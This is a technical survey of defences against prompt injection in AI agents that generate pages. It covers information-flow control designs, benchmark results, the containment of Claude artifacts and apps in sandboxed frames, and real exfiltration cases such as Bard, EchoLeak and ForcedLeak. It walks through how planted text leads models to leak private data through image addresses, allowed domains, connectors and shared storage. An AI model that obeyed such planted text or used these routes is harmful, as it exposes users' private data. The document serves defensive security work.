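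The simplest remedy is to start a fresh conversation for each page. Costa and colleagues also describe a method that finds the part of the context that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from that part alone, so that more people can be allowed to see it. A person could also lower the label by hand. Kolluri and colleagues considered this but left it out of their agent, because whether it's appropriate to release private information depends so much on the situation. They preferred to ask for approval of each call.

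Someone also has to supply the labels. *SPIDES* (2026), which applies information-flow control to agents that use a browser, points out that a single set of readers for a whole website treats public reviews and confidential account details alike. Only the site's operator can supply finer labels. A ticket system records which staff may open each ticket, but the audience rule can use this only if the connector passes on those permissions with the text. Even then, the labels can be wrong. If a message reached more people than its address lines show, the rule will be stricter than necessary.

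### Keeping untrusted text away from the planning model

If the model that chooses the tools never reads the tickets, their labels don't attach to its decisions. Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model plans and calls tools, and a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers in named variables. The privileged model can't see what a variable contains, but it can pass the variable to a tool.

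CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, takes this further. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it, the privileged model writes a Python program from the user's request, and the program hands untrusted data to the quarantined model. For Ana's dashboard, the program might look like this:

```
tickets = ticket_system.read(status="open")
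topics = quarantined_model("name the product", tickets)
show_page(draw_chart(topics, tickets))
```

The model wrote the program before anything read the tickets, so an outsider's ticket can't add a fourth line to it. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the values against a policy before each tool call.

CaMeL's designers assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy and that only the data is hostile. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) credits CaMeL with fully protecting the choice of actions and the flow of data between them. It finds that CaMeL does not protect against a tool that misbehaves, such as the malicious connector server described earlier, or against text that distorts the model's judgement without giving it an instruction. For example, a customer can still get a complaint filed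 as urgent by exaggerating it.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, makes the same assumptions but plans one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the current context, FIDES hides that data in a variable. The planning model can open the variable, but then its context takes on the stricter label and the policy may block later tool calls. The planning model can also ask a quarantined model a question and limit the answer to yes or no or a choice from a list. Such an answer can carry very little of an attacker's text, so a policy may treat it more leniently.

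That leniency is riskier when there are many answers. If a quarantined model sorts two hundred tickets into eight categories, each choice carries three bits. The total is 600 bits, or 75 characters of ordinary text, which is enough for a customer's name and postal address. A safer design gives each ticket to a separate run of the quarantined model, so that each run can reveal only what was in its own ticket.

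FIDES guarantees what its designers, Costa and colleagues, call explicit secrecy. It stops the agent from copying secret data directly to a place where an attacker can see it, but it doesn't stop leaks through the agent's choices. If the agent posts a public notice only when a secret balance is high, anyone who sees the notice learns that the balance is high. The designers accepted this limit because preventing such leaks would rule out nearly every public action after the agent reads private data.

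Seeking a stronger guarantee, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) designed a small programming language for agents in *The LLMbda Calculus*. They gave a computer-checked proof that secrets can't influence public outputs except through whether a program finishes. They also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Its labels could miss what a program revealed by *not* doing something, and an untracked retry loop around the interpreter could leak a secret one bit at a time. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that CaMeL's own designers had demonstrated two side channels against it. Exploiting these leaks takes more skill than asking for addresses in a hidden part of a page, but they show that the guarantee depends on the quality of the tracking.

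### What the guarantees cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, with planted injections. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, which could still open untrusted variables. With the checks on, no injection succeeded against either agent, after the researchers removed cases they thought the benchmark had scored wrongly.

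This result is good evidence that the checks enforce the labels, but it doesn't test whether a company could get the labels right. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so they knew in advance where every attack would come from.

The loss of usefulness was large. The figures are the percentages of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| GPT-4o agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
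|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding data in variables recovered much of the task completion lost to the checks, except in the travel tasks, where GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Both models are old now, so a current one would probably lose fewer tasks. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of banking tasks it completed. An agent written in their own language, with enforcement always on, roughly matched CaMeL without its checks and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

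Banking suffers because many of its tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The FIDES researchers found that the right steps depended on the data in 44% of banking tasks and 5% of office tasks. A ticket dashboard resembles the office tasks, because the assistant takes the same steps to read and count the tickets and draw the results, whatever the tickets contain. If Ana asked her assistant to "deal with the urgent ones", its next steps would depend on what the tickets contained. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* calls tasks of this kind the deepest open problem in the field. The usual answer is to ask the user, but the attacker can then try to deceive the user, and repeated requests wear the user out.

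Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, think the comparison with an unprotected agent is unfair, because in real use that agent would have to ask for approval before every consequential action. They counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents completed without asking for approval. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and their own agent, Prudentia, 59.1%. Prudentia did better than FIDES because it takes the labels and policies into account when it plans. An agent with guarantees can therefore do more work alone. This is a fair point about agents that act, but it matters less for a dashboard, where the main risk is in what the agent writes.

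Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of text. If a message lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the message once instead of approving ten separate actions, but a careless endorsement then approves all ten.

The designs also use more computation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both to agents that operate a computer through its screen and reported a token overhead of 1.88 times for the CaMeL version and 29.6 times for the FIDES version, which sends the full history back to the planning model at every step.

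### Rougher controls: SAMOS and the Rule of Two

An organisation that can't change its assistant may be able to control the connectors. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, presents SAMOS, a gateway between the assistant and its MCP servers. A developer or administrator labels the confidentiality of the data each tool reads, and of the place it writes to, as "high" or "low". The gateway keeps a running label for the session and blocks calls that break the policy. Other labels can limit a tool's access to files or the network.

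Ntousakis tried SAMOS on one known attack, in which an outsider's issue in a public GitHub repository led an agent to copy private data into that repository. After the agent had read the public issue, SAMOS blocked it from reading a private repository. Ntousakis didn't run a benchmark, so we don't know how many tasks SAMOS would prevent an agent from completing, but this example suggests it could be many. Ana's assistant has to read outsiders' text and private records together, and her ticket connector returns both in one response, so one label per tool can't separate them. Ntousakis acknowledges that two levels may be too coarse and that someone has to set the labels by hand. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) presents another lightweight system, FLOWSEAL, which also tracks data at the level of tool calls.

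Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of three properties within one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change something or communicate externally. If a task requires all three, a person has to supervise. The rule needs no labels. It builds on the lethal trifecta and widens its third part to cover harmful changes as well as leaks.

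The dashboard already has untrustworthy input and private data, so under the rule its page must not be able to contact outsiders. In Meta's example, a travel assistant may open addresses that came from trusted sources, but not addresses that it composed itself. The same restriction could apply to a page's links. Meta also allows an agent to change properties partway through a session. For instance, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose outside communication before it opens internal systems.

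The rule is useful for spotting a dangerous design early. It is much less useful for judging a particular page, because sharing a page with Ben and sending one to an attacker both fall under "communicate externally". Meta warns that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or misinformation in their answers, and that users may approve a warning without reading it.

### Writing the page before reading the data

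The model may not need to read the tickets to write a dashboard that displays them. The host can give the model Ana's request and a list of the fields in a ticket, such as product, date and status. The model writes the layout and the charting code. Fixed software then fetches the tickets and fills them in when somebody views the dashboard.

If no model reads the data, an outsider's ticket can't influence the page's code, and the model writing that code can't put a customer's address into a link because it doesn't know any addresses. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends essentially this design for an assistant that answers questions from a database. The model writes the query and the code that analyses and charts the results, and the code processes the data without showing it to any model.

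That is one of ten case studies in which they apply six patterns, CaMeL's among them. All six follow one principle: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The patterns differ in how much the model may see:

- In the action-selector pattern, the model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. Ana could choose between ready-made reports by describing what she wanted.
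- In plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of tool calls before reading anything. A hostile ticket can't add a call, but it can still change what a permitted call sends.
- In map-reduce, a separate model reads each ticket and returns a tightly limited answer, such as a product name from a list. A hostile ticket can then misfile only itself.

The remaining pattern, context minimisation, removes the user's request before the model processes the results, in case the user has pasted in something malicious. The paper supports the patterns by argument and has no benchmark. Its authors doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so they deliberately give up generality.

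For Ana, the main loss is that the model can't check its work against the data. It won't detect that half the dates are in another format or that one product appears under two names. It also can't summarise complaints. Map-reduce restores some of this ability, since many charts need only a category for each ticket.

The fixed software that fills in the data has to insert every value as plain text, because a ticket that contains HTML would otherwise become part of the page and run in Ana's browser without any model having read it. The field names must also come from someone trustworthy, so they can't be names that customers can edit. Once the page contains the tickets, the audience rule applies to it again, including to any columns it doesn't display. The host can limit what sharing would expose by supplying only the fields the page displays, or only totals. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise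 warn that running the analysis code in a sandbox doesn't stop its charts from revealing what's in the database.

### Building the page from approved components

The model could also describe the page without writing any code. Google's *Introducing A2UI* presents an open format for this. The host application keeps a catalogue of components approved by its developers, such as cards, buttons and text fields. The model sends a description of which ones to use, and the host draws them with its own code. Google Cloud explains that the description separates the tree of components from the values they display, and claims that a remote agent therefore can't inject code or steal credentials through the interface.

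The claim about code holds as long as the host's own components are sound. A model that can only ask for a table can't write a script that waits for Ana to look away and then contacts a server. Keeping the values separate also works well with writing the page before the model reads the data, because the model can choose a table and name its columns, and the host can fetch the rows.

But components can still leak data. Google Cloud's list includes an image component, and if the model is allowed to choose the image's web address, the quickest leak from the ticket example is possible again without any script. The host should load images only from addresses it has approved or embed them in the page, and it needs a similar rule for links.

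Components can also mislead. Uddin and Hajira (2026), in *AegisUI*, built 4,000 artificial interface descriptions, all of which passed the format's validity checks. A quarter were malicious. Some of these had a button labelled "View invoice" that deleted an account, and others connected an ordinary display to a private field such as a salary band. The best of three detectors caught 148 of the 200 malicious descriptions in the test set, with three false alarms among 600 benign ones. The researchers haven't tried the detectors on a real product, where attackers would adapt.

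For private fields, a permission check seems more suitable than a detector. A component names the field it displays, so the host can check whether the viewer may read that field and refuse the connection if not. Misleading buttons are harder to prevent, although the host can write the labels for dangerous actions itself.

The model loses some design freedom, but a chart, a table and a filter would be enough for Ana's dashboard. Developers may be tempted to allow more freedom. A2UI's website shows a range from ready-made widgets to screens assembled from components to generated code, but the guarantee against injected code doesn't cover generated code. *Software as Content* (2026) describes Jelly, a research system that also puts a structured description between the request and the interface, though for design rather than security reasons.

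### Which guarantees cover the page's content

CaMeL and FIDES mainly protect tool calls. By default, FIDES checks policies only before tools run and treats replies to the user as harmless, including a dashboard that appears in the chat window. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* notes that CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded harm done through text, such as a poisoned document that produces a misleading summary. In some of the cases that Costa and colleagues removed from their count of successful injections, the attack had likewise changed the wording of an answer without changing the agent's actions or breaching confidentiality.

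If the quarantined model writes the page, an attacker may control all of it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make this point about e-mail, where a quarantined model that can't send anything can still hide sensitive data in a reply it drafts. The privileged model then passes on the draft without seeing its contents.

| Design | What it controls | What it guarantees about the page |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The program's steps and the data given to tools | Nothing by default; a designer can add a rule for final answers |
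| FIDES | Tool calls, by label | Nothing by default; the page has a label that the host can check |
| SAMOS | Calls that pass through the gateway | Nothing, if the host displays the page itself |
| Rule of Two | Which abilities an agent may combine | Nothing directly |
| Page written before the data | What the model can read | Outsiders' text can't shape the code, but the filled page is still private |
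| Approved components | What the model can ask the host to draw | No code from the model runs, but values and labels can still leak or mislead |

FIDES already labels its final answers, so a modest change could extend it to the page. The host would treat showing, saving and sharing a page as tool calls, each with a known set of readers, and apply the audience rule to them.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) seems to contain the closest published test of such a rule. Its attacks plant false data that imitates the structure of a tool's response, so that a model picks out the wrong value. The researchers extended CaMeL's policies to catch unsafe data in the final answer as well as in tool calls. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence and 25.0% of the time with CaMeL's two models but no tracking. Tracking direct copying lowered the rate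 only slightly, to 23.1%. Only a strict mode, which also tracked how data affected the program's choices, reduced it to zero.

This suggests that a rule on content can work, but only with the stricter tracking that FIDES's designers considered impractical for general use. The researchers add that complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a benchmark. They also tested answers, not web pages. An answer is finished when the check runs, but a page's scripts can rearrange its data afterwards. The host would therefore have to give the whole file every label that applies to anything in it, and check again whenever the page fetched something new.

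## Tests of generated pages in shipping products

The strict tracking that stopped every attack in that benchmark is still a research design. Claude's artifacts, a shipping product, depend mainly on containing the page after the model has written it. Anthropic documents the containment in some detail and Pluto Security has attacked it from outside, so artifacts show fairly well how the browser rules work in practice. Anthropic changed several of the rules during 2026, and parts of Pluto's account are now out of date.

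### How Claude contains an artifact

Suppose Ana builds her ticket dashboard in Claude Code. Anthropic serves it from a subdomain of `claudeusercontent.com` that no other artifact uses, and `claude.ai`, where she is logged in, shows it in a frame. Because the origins differ, the dashboard can't read her login or anything another artifact has saved.

Pluto printed most of the page's Content Security Policy. `default-src` and `connect-src` were `'self'`, so the page could contact only its own subdomain. `form-action 'self'` applied the same limit to forms, and the policy also included `webrtc 'block'`. Scripts written in the page could run, and `'unsafe-eval'` let them run text as code. The policy is close to the strict one for the ticket dashboard, with `'self'` in place of `'none'`. That difference matters little for a leak, because a request to the page's own subdomain goes to Anthropic,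 whose logs an attacker can't read.

Anthropic has since loosened the policy. According to the current Claude Code documentation, *Share session output as artifacts*, a page can load fonts from Google Fonts and scripts from five public JavaScript library hosts: cdnjs, unpkg, parts of jsDelivr, and the Tailwind and jQuery hosts. The policy still blocks all outside images, and scripts can send requests only to the page's own subdomain and the Google Fonts servers.

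This lets the model use a ready-made charting library. But unpkg and jsDelivr deliver packages from npm, a public JavaScript registry that, as PromptArmor cautions, accepts packages from its users, so an attacker can publish code there for a page to load. This adds little directly to what a hostile page can do, since its own scripts can already do anything the policy allows. The bigger concern is that if a page loads the latest version of a package, that code can change after somebody has checked the page. A request for a script can also carry data in its address, although the data goes to the library host and not to the attacker.

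### What the network test covered

Pluto built a probe artifact that tried to reach a server under Pluto's control in five ways: script requests through `fetch` and `XMLHttpRequest`, a WebSocket, an image, and `sendBeacon`, which sends a short message in the background. The browser blocked all five, and the server logged nothing.

The table sets these probes against the exits that the browser specifications leave to the designer.

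| Exit | Pluto's result | What the design provides |
|---|---|---|
| Requests made by scripts | Blocked | `connect-src` limits them |
| Images | Blocked | Only images from the page's own origin or embedded in it |
| WebSocket | Blocked | `connect-src` limits it |
| Script files from outside | No test reported | Nothing from outside in Pluto's copy of the policy; five public hosts now |
| Forms | No test reported | `form-action 'self'` |
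| WebRTC | No test reported | `webrtc 'block'`, in browsers that support it |
| Links and navigation | No test reported | Nothing in the page's own policy; depends on `claude.ai` |
| Pop-ups | No test reported | Depends on the frame's sandbox settings |
| DNS lookups | No test reported | Nothing against a lookup alone |
| Copy and paste | No test reported | Nothing against ordinary copying |
| Message bridge | Tested separately | Declared connectors and viewer approval |

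Pluto's five probes support a narrower claim than its conclusion that an artifact "cannot talk to anyone". The policy's wording makes a leak through a form unlikely, but the policy has no rule for navigation. A script might still leak the customers' addresses that way, depending on `claude.ai`'s own `frame-src` directive, which Pluto doesn't print, and on how the browser applies it. One more probe would have settled this for the browser Pluto used, which it doesn't name.

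Pluto sells security services, so it had a commercial reason to find problems. That makes its report that the network rules held somewhat more believable, though this is only one test by one firm. Pluto also says that pages with connectors can't be made public. That was Anthropic's rule in July 2026 but no longer is, so Pluto probably ran the test before the policy changed.

### What the publishing server checks

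Pluto also used its proxy to alter the requests that Claude Code sends when it publishes a page. The server rejected a request with an unrecognised field, accepted no field that sets who may view the page, and made each new page visible only to its owner. Pluto found no way for an agent to make a page public through this request. An outsider's ticket could still steer the model into hiding two hundred addresses in Ana's dashboard, but a person would have to share the dashboard.

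The server did not check the page's contents in this way. When Pluto replaced the HTML in transit and left the rest of the request alone, the server published the substitute. This shows that the server neither scans the page nor checks that the model wrote it. An outsider couldn't easily make the same swap, because he would first need control of the connection between Ana's computer and Anthropic.

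A scan would miss well-disguised data, but it might catch a plain list of passwords or a table copied in by mistake. Without a scan, a company can partly compensate by using its audit log, which records publishing and sharing, and Anthropic's Compliance API, an interface for administrators' software that can retrieve the contents of any version. But it would be checking pages after they were published, and perhaps after somebody had shared them. The publishing request isn't much help to an investigator either, because Pluto found that a field that seems meant to record whether a person was involved had the same value every time.

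### Who can open the page

Artifacts start private. The current sharing rules vary by plan:

| Plan | Colleagues | Anyone with the link | Named outsiders, by e-mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Not offered | Only artifacts made in a chat before 16 September 2026 | Not offered |
| Pro, Max and Ultra | Not offered separately | Yes | Yes |
| Team | Yes | Off until an owner of the organisation's account allows it | On by default |
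| Enterprise | Yes | Off until an owner of the organisation's account allows it | Off by default |

Pluto reports that external sharing was already on in its company account, while Anthropic documents it as off by default. An administrator should check the actual setting.

As the e-mail column shows, Ana could invite a supplier by e-mail on a Team plan even when public links are off. An administrator might easily miss this and assume that pages stay inside the company. If Ana gave the supplier permission to edit, he could invite other people. Anthropic notifies the page's owner of such changes and allows at most fifty outsiders per artifact. An earlier version of the same article said that outsiders couldn't invite anyone.

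Most publicly linked artifacts now open without a Claude account. According to Anthropic's earlier article, nearly every shared artifact used to require one. Pluto found that links from paid plans contain an identifier nobody can guess, and that the server sends search engines an instruction not to index the page. This keeps strangers from finding the dashboard, but anyone who receives the link can forward it.

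Companies with the strictest data settings have fewer choices. *Use live artifacts in Claude Cowork* describes an older kind of page, made in Anthropic's desktop agent, that people can share only inside their organisation. Anthropic has replaced it for most customers but keeps it for organisations that manage their own encryption keys, store no data with Anthropic, or use a configuration for American health-privacy law.

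Sharing a page gives people access to an address whose content can change. When Claude publishes an update, everyone with the page open sees it at once, unless the owner has chosen a fixed version for viewers. Suppose Ana shares a harmless dashboard with the sales team and later asks Claude to add notes from her mail. Unless she has chosen a fixed version, the team gets the notes and anything hidden with them. Claude Code asks before it changes a public page, but its documentation doesn't list a prompt for ordinary updates to a page shared with colleagues.

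### Pages that call connectors when opened

A dashboard with tickets copied into it goes out of date and shows everyone the same tickets. A page can instead call connectors each time somebody opens it. When Claude publishes such a page, it declares which connectors the page may use, and the page can't call any others. The page sends its request to `claude.ai`, which makes the call through the viewer's account. If Ben opens Ana's dashboard, he sees the tickets he has permission to read.

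For data fetched this way, the design enforces something close to the audience rule without any labels, because the ticket system already stores Ben's permissions and checks them on every call. Data that the model copied into the page while writing it gets no such check. Claude can also build a page with data from connector software running on Ana's computer. The published page can't call that software, so it can only contain a copy of the data. A dashboard may well contain both fetched and copied data, and they look the same on the screen.

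Pluto tested part of this boundary. A colleague without a calendar connector opened an artifact that used one, and was refused and invited to connect his own account. The network traffic showed that the parent page made every call under the viewer's session, with nothing to identify the author. The code inside the artifact held no access token. Ben therefore can't use Ana's page to read her calendar.

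The test shows that a viewer can't use the author's access, but it doesn't rule out the page's code misusing the viewer's access. Once Ben has approved the connectors, code that Ana's assistant wrote after reading an outsider's ticket can make calls in his name. Pluto therefore goes too far in saying that the mechanism prevents any potential "confused-deputy scenarios", in which an attacker tricks a program into misusing somebody else's authority.

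New tickets are also dangerous. The page fetches them without involving the model, so safeguards in the model can't help. If the page inserts a ticket as HTML, the ticket could run a script, as it could on a page written before the data, but Ben has already given this page access. An artifact has no fixed software to insert the values safely, because the model writes that code too.

In July 2026 Anthropic barred public links to pages with connectors on every plan. These pages can now have public links, but their connector calls don't run for viewers who are signed out or outside the author's organisation. Those viewers see the rest of the page, including any data the model copied into it.

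Live sharing, a test feature of the Claude Data dashboard template, is an exception to the rule about the viewer's own account. It shows colleagues results from the author's connection. If Ana used it, people in her company could see results that their own accounts wouldn't give them, and she would have to decide whether they should.

### How a contained page can still leak data

An artifact's buttons can write through connectors, so private data can leak the same way it can through any message bridge with write access. A hostile script could copy Ben's tickets into a reply to the outsider who planted the text.

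Anthropic describes these controls as something a viewer selects, but a script in the page can usually call the function behind them without a click. The documentation mentions no check by `claude.ai` that a person clicked, and Pluto doesn't report testing for one.

Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them?* explains that artifacts can't use connector tools that need approval for each action, so the only write tools left to them are those that a user or administrator has allowed to run without asking. For Ana's company, the simplest way to block this route is to require approval for every tool that posts, sends or edits, which should make those tools unavailable to artifacts. Buttons that rely on those tools would then stop working on legitimate pages too.

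Private data can also leak through storage. Artifacts can save up to 100 megabytes between visits, either privately for each viewer or in shared storage that all viewers can read. Whoever builds the page chooses where each piece of data goes, and the builder is often the model, which may have read a hostile ticket.

Pluto reasoned that a page asking for passwords would have nowhere to send them. Shared storage weakens that argument, because a page could save what a colleague types, or the results of connector calls, where other viewers can read them. Suppose Ana shares her dashboard by public link and Ben, inside the company, approves its connectors. A script in the page fetches his tickets and saves them in shared storage. Anthropic says that outsiders with the link can read an artifact's saved information once they sign in to Claude, though they can't change it. If the outsider who wrote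 the ticket has the link, he could read Ben's tickets without access to the ticket system.

This path follows from the documented rules, but Pluto doesn't report testing it. It works only if the company allows public links, Ben accepts the connectors and the storage, and the attacker gets the link. Anthropic may also block the combination in some way it hasn't documented. The July documentation for Claude Code said that an artifact couldn't store form input and that pages with connectors couldn't be public. Either restriction ruled out this path, but the current version contains neither statement.

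Sharing the page is still the most obvious way for private data to leak, because every recipient also gets the data the page doesn't display. Running connectors through the viewer's account doesn't prevent this, because the page already contains a copy of the data, which recipients can read without a connector call. Ana would have to ask Claude to remove the unused fields before sharing, then have somebody check the source, which she probably can't read herself.

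A shared page can also carry instructions into another person's assistant, which Anthropic seems to have anticipated. When Claude Code reads an artifact that somebody else made, it gets a summary that describes any instructions in the page rather than passing them on. It also needs the user's approval to read a public artifact from another organisation, even in the mode where an automatic classifier normally replaces approvals. Treating these pages as hostile is appropriate, but the protection is incomplete because Claude Code saves the full source to a file, which Claude may open when it needs the exact text. Anthropic also suggests giving pages a button that copies a prompt for the user to paste back into Claude. If a stranger made the page, the model would receive the pasted prompt as the user's own words.

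### What each approval covers

Claude Code used to ask before publishing any new artifact. It now publishes without asking when Claude makes an ordinary page in response to a prompt the user typed. This is defensible because only the owner can see the new page, and people may read approval requests if there are fewer of them. But two hundred customers' addresses could go into a page on Anthropic's servers without Ana approving that step.

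The remaining approvals cover different things:

| Approval | Who gives it | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a page that declares connectors or downloads | The author | That publication | Whether the page holds hidden data |
| Changing a public page | The author | Changes for the rest of the conversation | What each later change adds |
| First use of connectors | Each viewer | The apps and tools listed, on later visits too | What each call contains and where its results go |
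| First use of shared storage | Each viewer | Letting other viewers see saved data | Which data the page will save |
| Sharing | The owner or an editor | Who may open the page | Later versions, unless the owner fixes one |

In Claude Code's automatic mode, the classifier can review the first two in the author's place.

The connector approval matters most, because it lets the page act in the viewer's name. Claude shows Ben which apps and tools the dashboard will use, and he can turn off individual tools. If he let the page read tickets but not reply to them, the script described earlier couldn't post anything. But he makes this choice once, before seeing what the page does, and it applies to later visits. Anthropic doesn't say whether he gets a new prompt if the page's code changes but its list of tools doesn't. If he doesn't, his approval of a harmless dashboard would also cover a later version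 that is harmful.

Claude declares the list of tools, so a ticket that steers the model could lead it to include more than the dashboard needs. Claude Code compares the declared names with those the connector offers, which catches misspelt names but not unnecessary tools. Only Ana, when she approves the page for publishing, and Ben, when he gives his approval on opening it, could notice that a chart of ticket counts would be allowed to send mail.

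### MCP Apps and ChatGPT apps

A page in a chat can also come from a connector's developer. OpenAI introduced such pages in ChatGPT in October 2025 with a preview of its Apps SDK. In November, a post on the Model Context Protocol (2025) blog proposed a shared standard, MCP Apps, whose first version allowed only HTML in sandboxed iframes. A server attaches a page to one of its tools, and the host displays the page in the chat when the assistant calls that tool. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, also displays MCP Apps, in a frame whose address the editor controls. With Google's A2UI, the host instead draws the interface from approved components.

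A developer usually writes these pages in advance, and the host passes in the tool's results afterwards. In that case, an outsider's ticket can't affect the page's code, just as it couldn't affect the dashboard written before the model read any data. The attacker to plan for is the connector server, which supplies both the page and the results.

When Frédéric Barthelet, co-founder of the MCP hosting company Alpic, inspected ChatGPT, he found each app in a frame inside another frame, and he says Claude does the same. Barthelet (2026), in *Why MCP and ChatGPT Apps Use Double Iframes*, explains the design by working through simpler ones that fail:

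- If the host puts the app's HTML directly into an ordinary iframe, the app shares ChatGPT's origin and its CSP. The policy blocks the app's scripts, and loosening it would let the app read ChatGPT's stored data.
- If the host sandboxes that frame with a throwaway origin, ChatGPT is safe, but the app can't use cookies or save anything in the browser.
- If the frame loads the app from its developer's server, the app has an origin of its own. ChatGPT would then have to add every developer's domain to its `frame-src`.

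The two frames solve all three problems. The outer frame loads a small, fixed page from a domain the host controls, with a separate subdomain for each app. That page puts the app's HTML in the inner frame, which takes on the subdomain's origin. The app can save data under that origin but can't read ChatGPT's data or another app's. The host needs to list only one domain in its `frame-src`.

The outer frame may also stop the inner page from navigating to an attacker's server. Barthelet describes the app's network policy as belonging to the outer frame. In a copy of the MCP Apps specification hosted by Glama, an app that declares no nested frames gets `frame-src 'none'`. If that rule applies to the outer frame, it should block the navigation. Barthelet doesn't discuss this, and somebody would need to test it in each browser.

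The network policy comes from lists that the app's developer supplies. `connectDomains` lists the servers that scripts may contact, `resourceDomains` lists the sources of images, scripts, stylesheets, fonts and media, and `frameDomains` lists the pages that the app may embed. An empty list permits nothing from outside. Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS* tells developers to declare every origin, including their own machine during development. Each entry in `resourceDomains` applies to all of its resource types, so it opens several routes by which data can leave. A developer who wants images from a server must also let it supply scripts. Datasette Apps has the same coupling.

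The lists protect an honest app from misbehaving code or misdirected data. They are much weaker against a dishonest developer, who can add his own server to them. Protection then depends on the host's review of the app, and a reviewer can't easily tell from a domain name what the app will send there.

These pages also have a message bridge. According to the documentation for Model Context Protocol's developer toolkit, *@modelcontextprotocol/ext-apps*, a page can call its server's tools through the host and send messages to the chat. Model Context Protocol's launch post (2026) adds that a page can update the model's context and open links in the user's browser. A hostile page could send the model an instruction even without network access, and the model may be able to use Ana's mail connector. Model Context Protocol's documentation also says that the host can limit which tools an app calls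 and turn off link opening. In a white paper on app security, OpenAI says that its apps return "narrowly scoped" information to the model. This reduces the risk if the scope excludes free text, because one sentence is enough for an instruction.

OpenAI adds its own restrictions. Its developer guidance says that an app can't use the browser's clipboard functions or built-in dialog boxes. It can embed other pages only if the developer declares their origins, and OpenAI asks for a justification and reviews the request. An embedded page runs under its own CSP, so if the app passes it private data, the app's list of destinations no longer limits where that data can go.

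In *Verifying URLs used in apps*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains that ChatGPT asks users to check every outside link in his app, while apps from some large companies show no such message. The reply refers him to `redirect_domains`, a setting where developers declare the sites their links lead to. Users therefore get a chance to stop before following an undeclared link. The developer calls the warning "unnecessary friction", and developers who agree have an incentive to declare as many sites as OpenAI will accept.

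These mostly describe how the system should behave, but two unconfirmed reports, each from a single developer, suggest that enforcement has been uneven. *View CSPs not sourced anymore for apps published in store* reports that ChatGPT returned an empty policy for a published app that had declared a policy. *Published Apps SDK widget updates / CSP behavior inconsistent after redeploy* reports that ChatGPT blocked a server the app had declared. The second fault broke an app without exposing anything. The first could be harmless or serious, depending on whether ChatGPT treats an empty policy as "permit nothing" or as no policy.

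Barthelet also reports that ChatGPT's developer mode had at one time stopped enforcing CSP, so apps that worked there failed once published. A containment test in that mode would have overstated how much the published product could leak. A probe like Pluto's has to run in the published app, under the policy that users' browsers receive.

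## Leaks through destinations the rules allowed

A correctly enforced network policy can still let private data out if a server on the allow-list stores or forwards what it receives. Researchers have demonstrated this in at least six AI products since 2023. Most were chat assistants that leaked data through an image request rather than a generated page. The cases still matter for Ana's dashboard because any product that lets pages contact outside servers needs the same kind of allow-list, and a script can send far more requests than a chat reply can.

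| Product | Reported to the vendor | Private data at risk | Permitted destination | Why it failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | September 2023 | Chat history | Google's own domains | Anyone can run a small program there | Probably a filter on image addresses; same policy |
| Writer | November 2023 | Uploaded files, chat history | A shared content network | Any customer of the network can receive data there | No more images or clickable links in replies |
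| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | January 2025 | Anything in Copilot's context | Microsoft Teams domains | A service there fetched outside addresses on request | A fix on Microsoft's servers |
| Salesforce Agentforce (ForcedLeak) | July 2025 | Customer and sales records | A domain on Salesforce's list | Its registration had expired | Domain recovered; output limited to trusted addresses |
| Superhuman | December 2025 | E-mail | `docs.google.com` | Google Forms accepts answers in a web address | Features disabled, then patched |
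| Claude Cowork | October 2025 for Claude's chat; January 2026 for Cowork | Files in the user's folder | Anthropic's API | It accepted uploads to anyone's account | Only the session's own token works |

### Servers that accept data from anyone

The earliest of these cases is in *Hacking Google Bard*, a post on Johann Rehberger's security blog, Embrace The Red. Google had just given Bard, its assistant at the time, access to users' mail and documents. Instructions planted in a document got Bard to put the opening words of the conversation into an image's address. The first version failed because Google's CSP blocked images from unknown servers. But the policy allowed every subdomain of `google.com`, and Google lets anyone run small programs, called Apps Scripts, on one of them. Rehberger wrote an Apps Script that copied any data sent in its address into a document he could read.

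Google confirmed a fix within a month, but didn't change the policy. Images still appeared, and Rehberger guessed that Google had started filtering data out of their addresses. In 2024 Embrace The Red reported that Apps Script could also receive data leaked from Colab, Google's notebook service. Colab showed a confirmation page before it followed outside links, but not before it followed links to Google's own domains.

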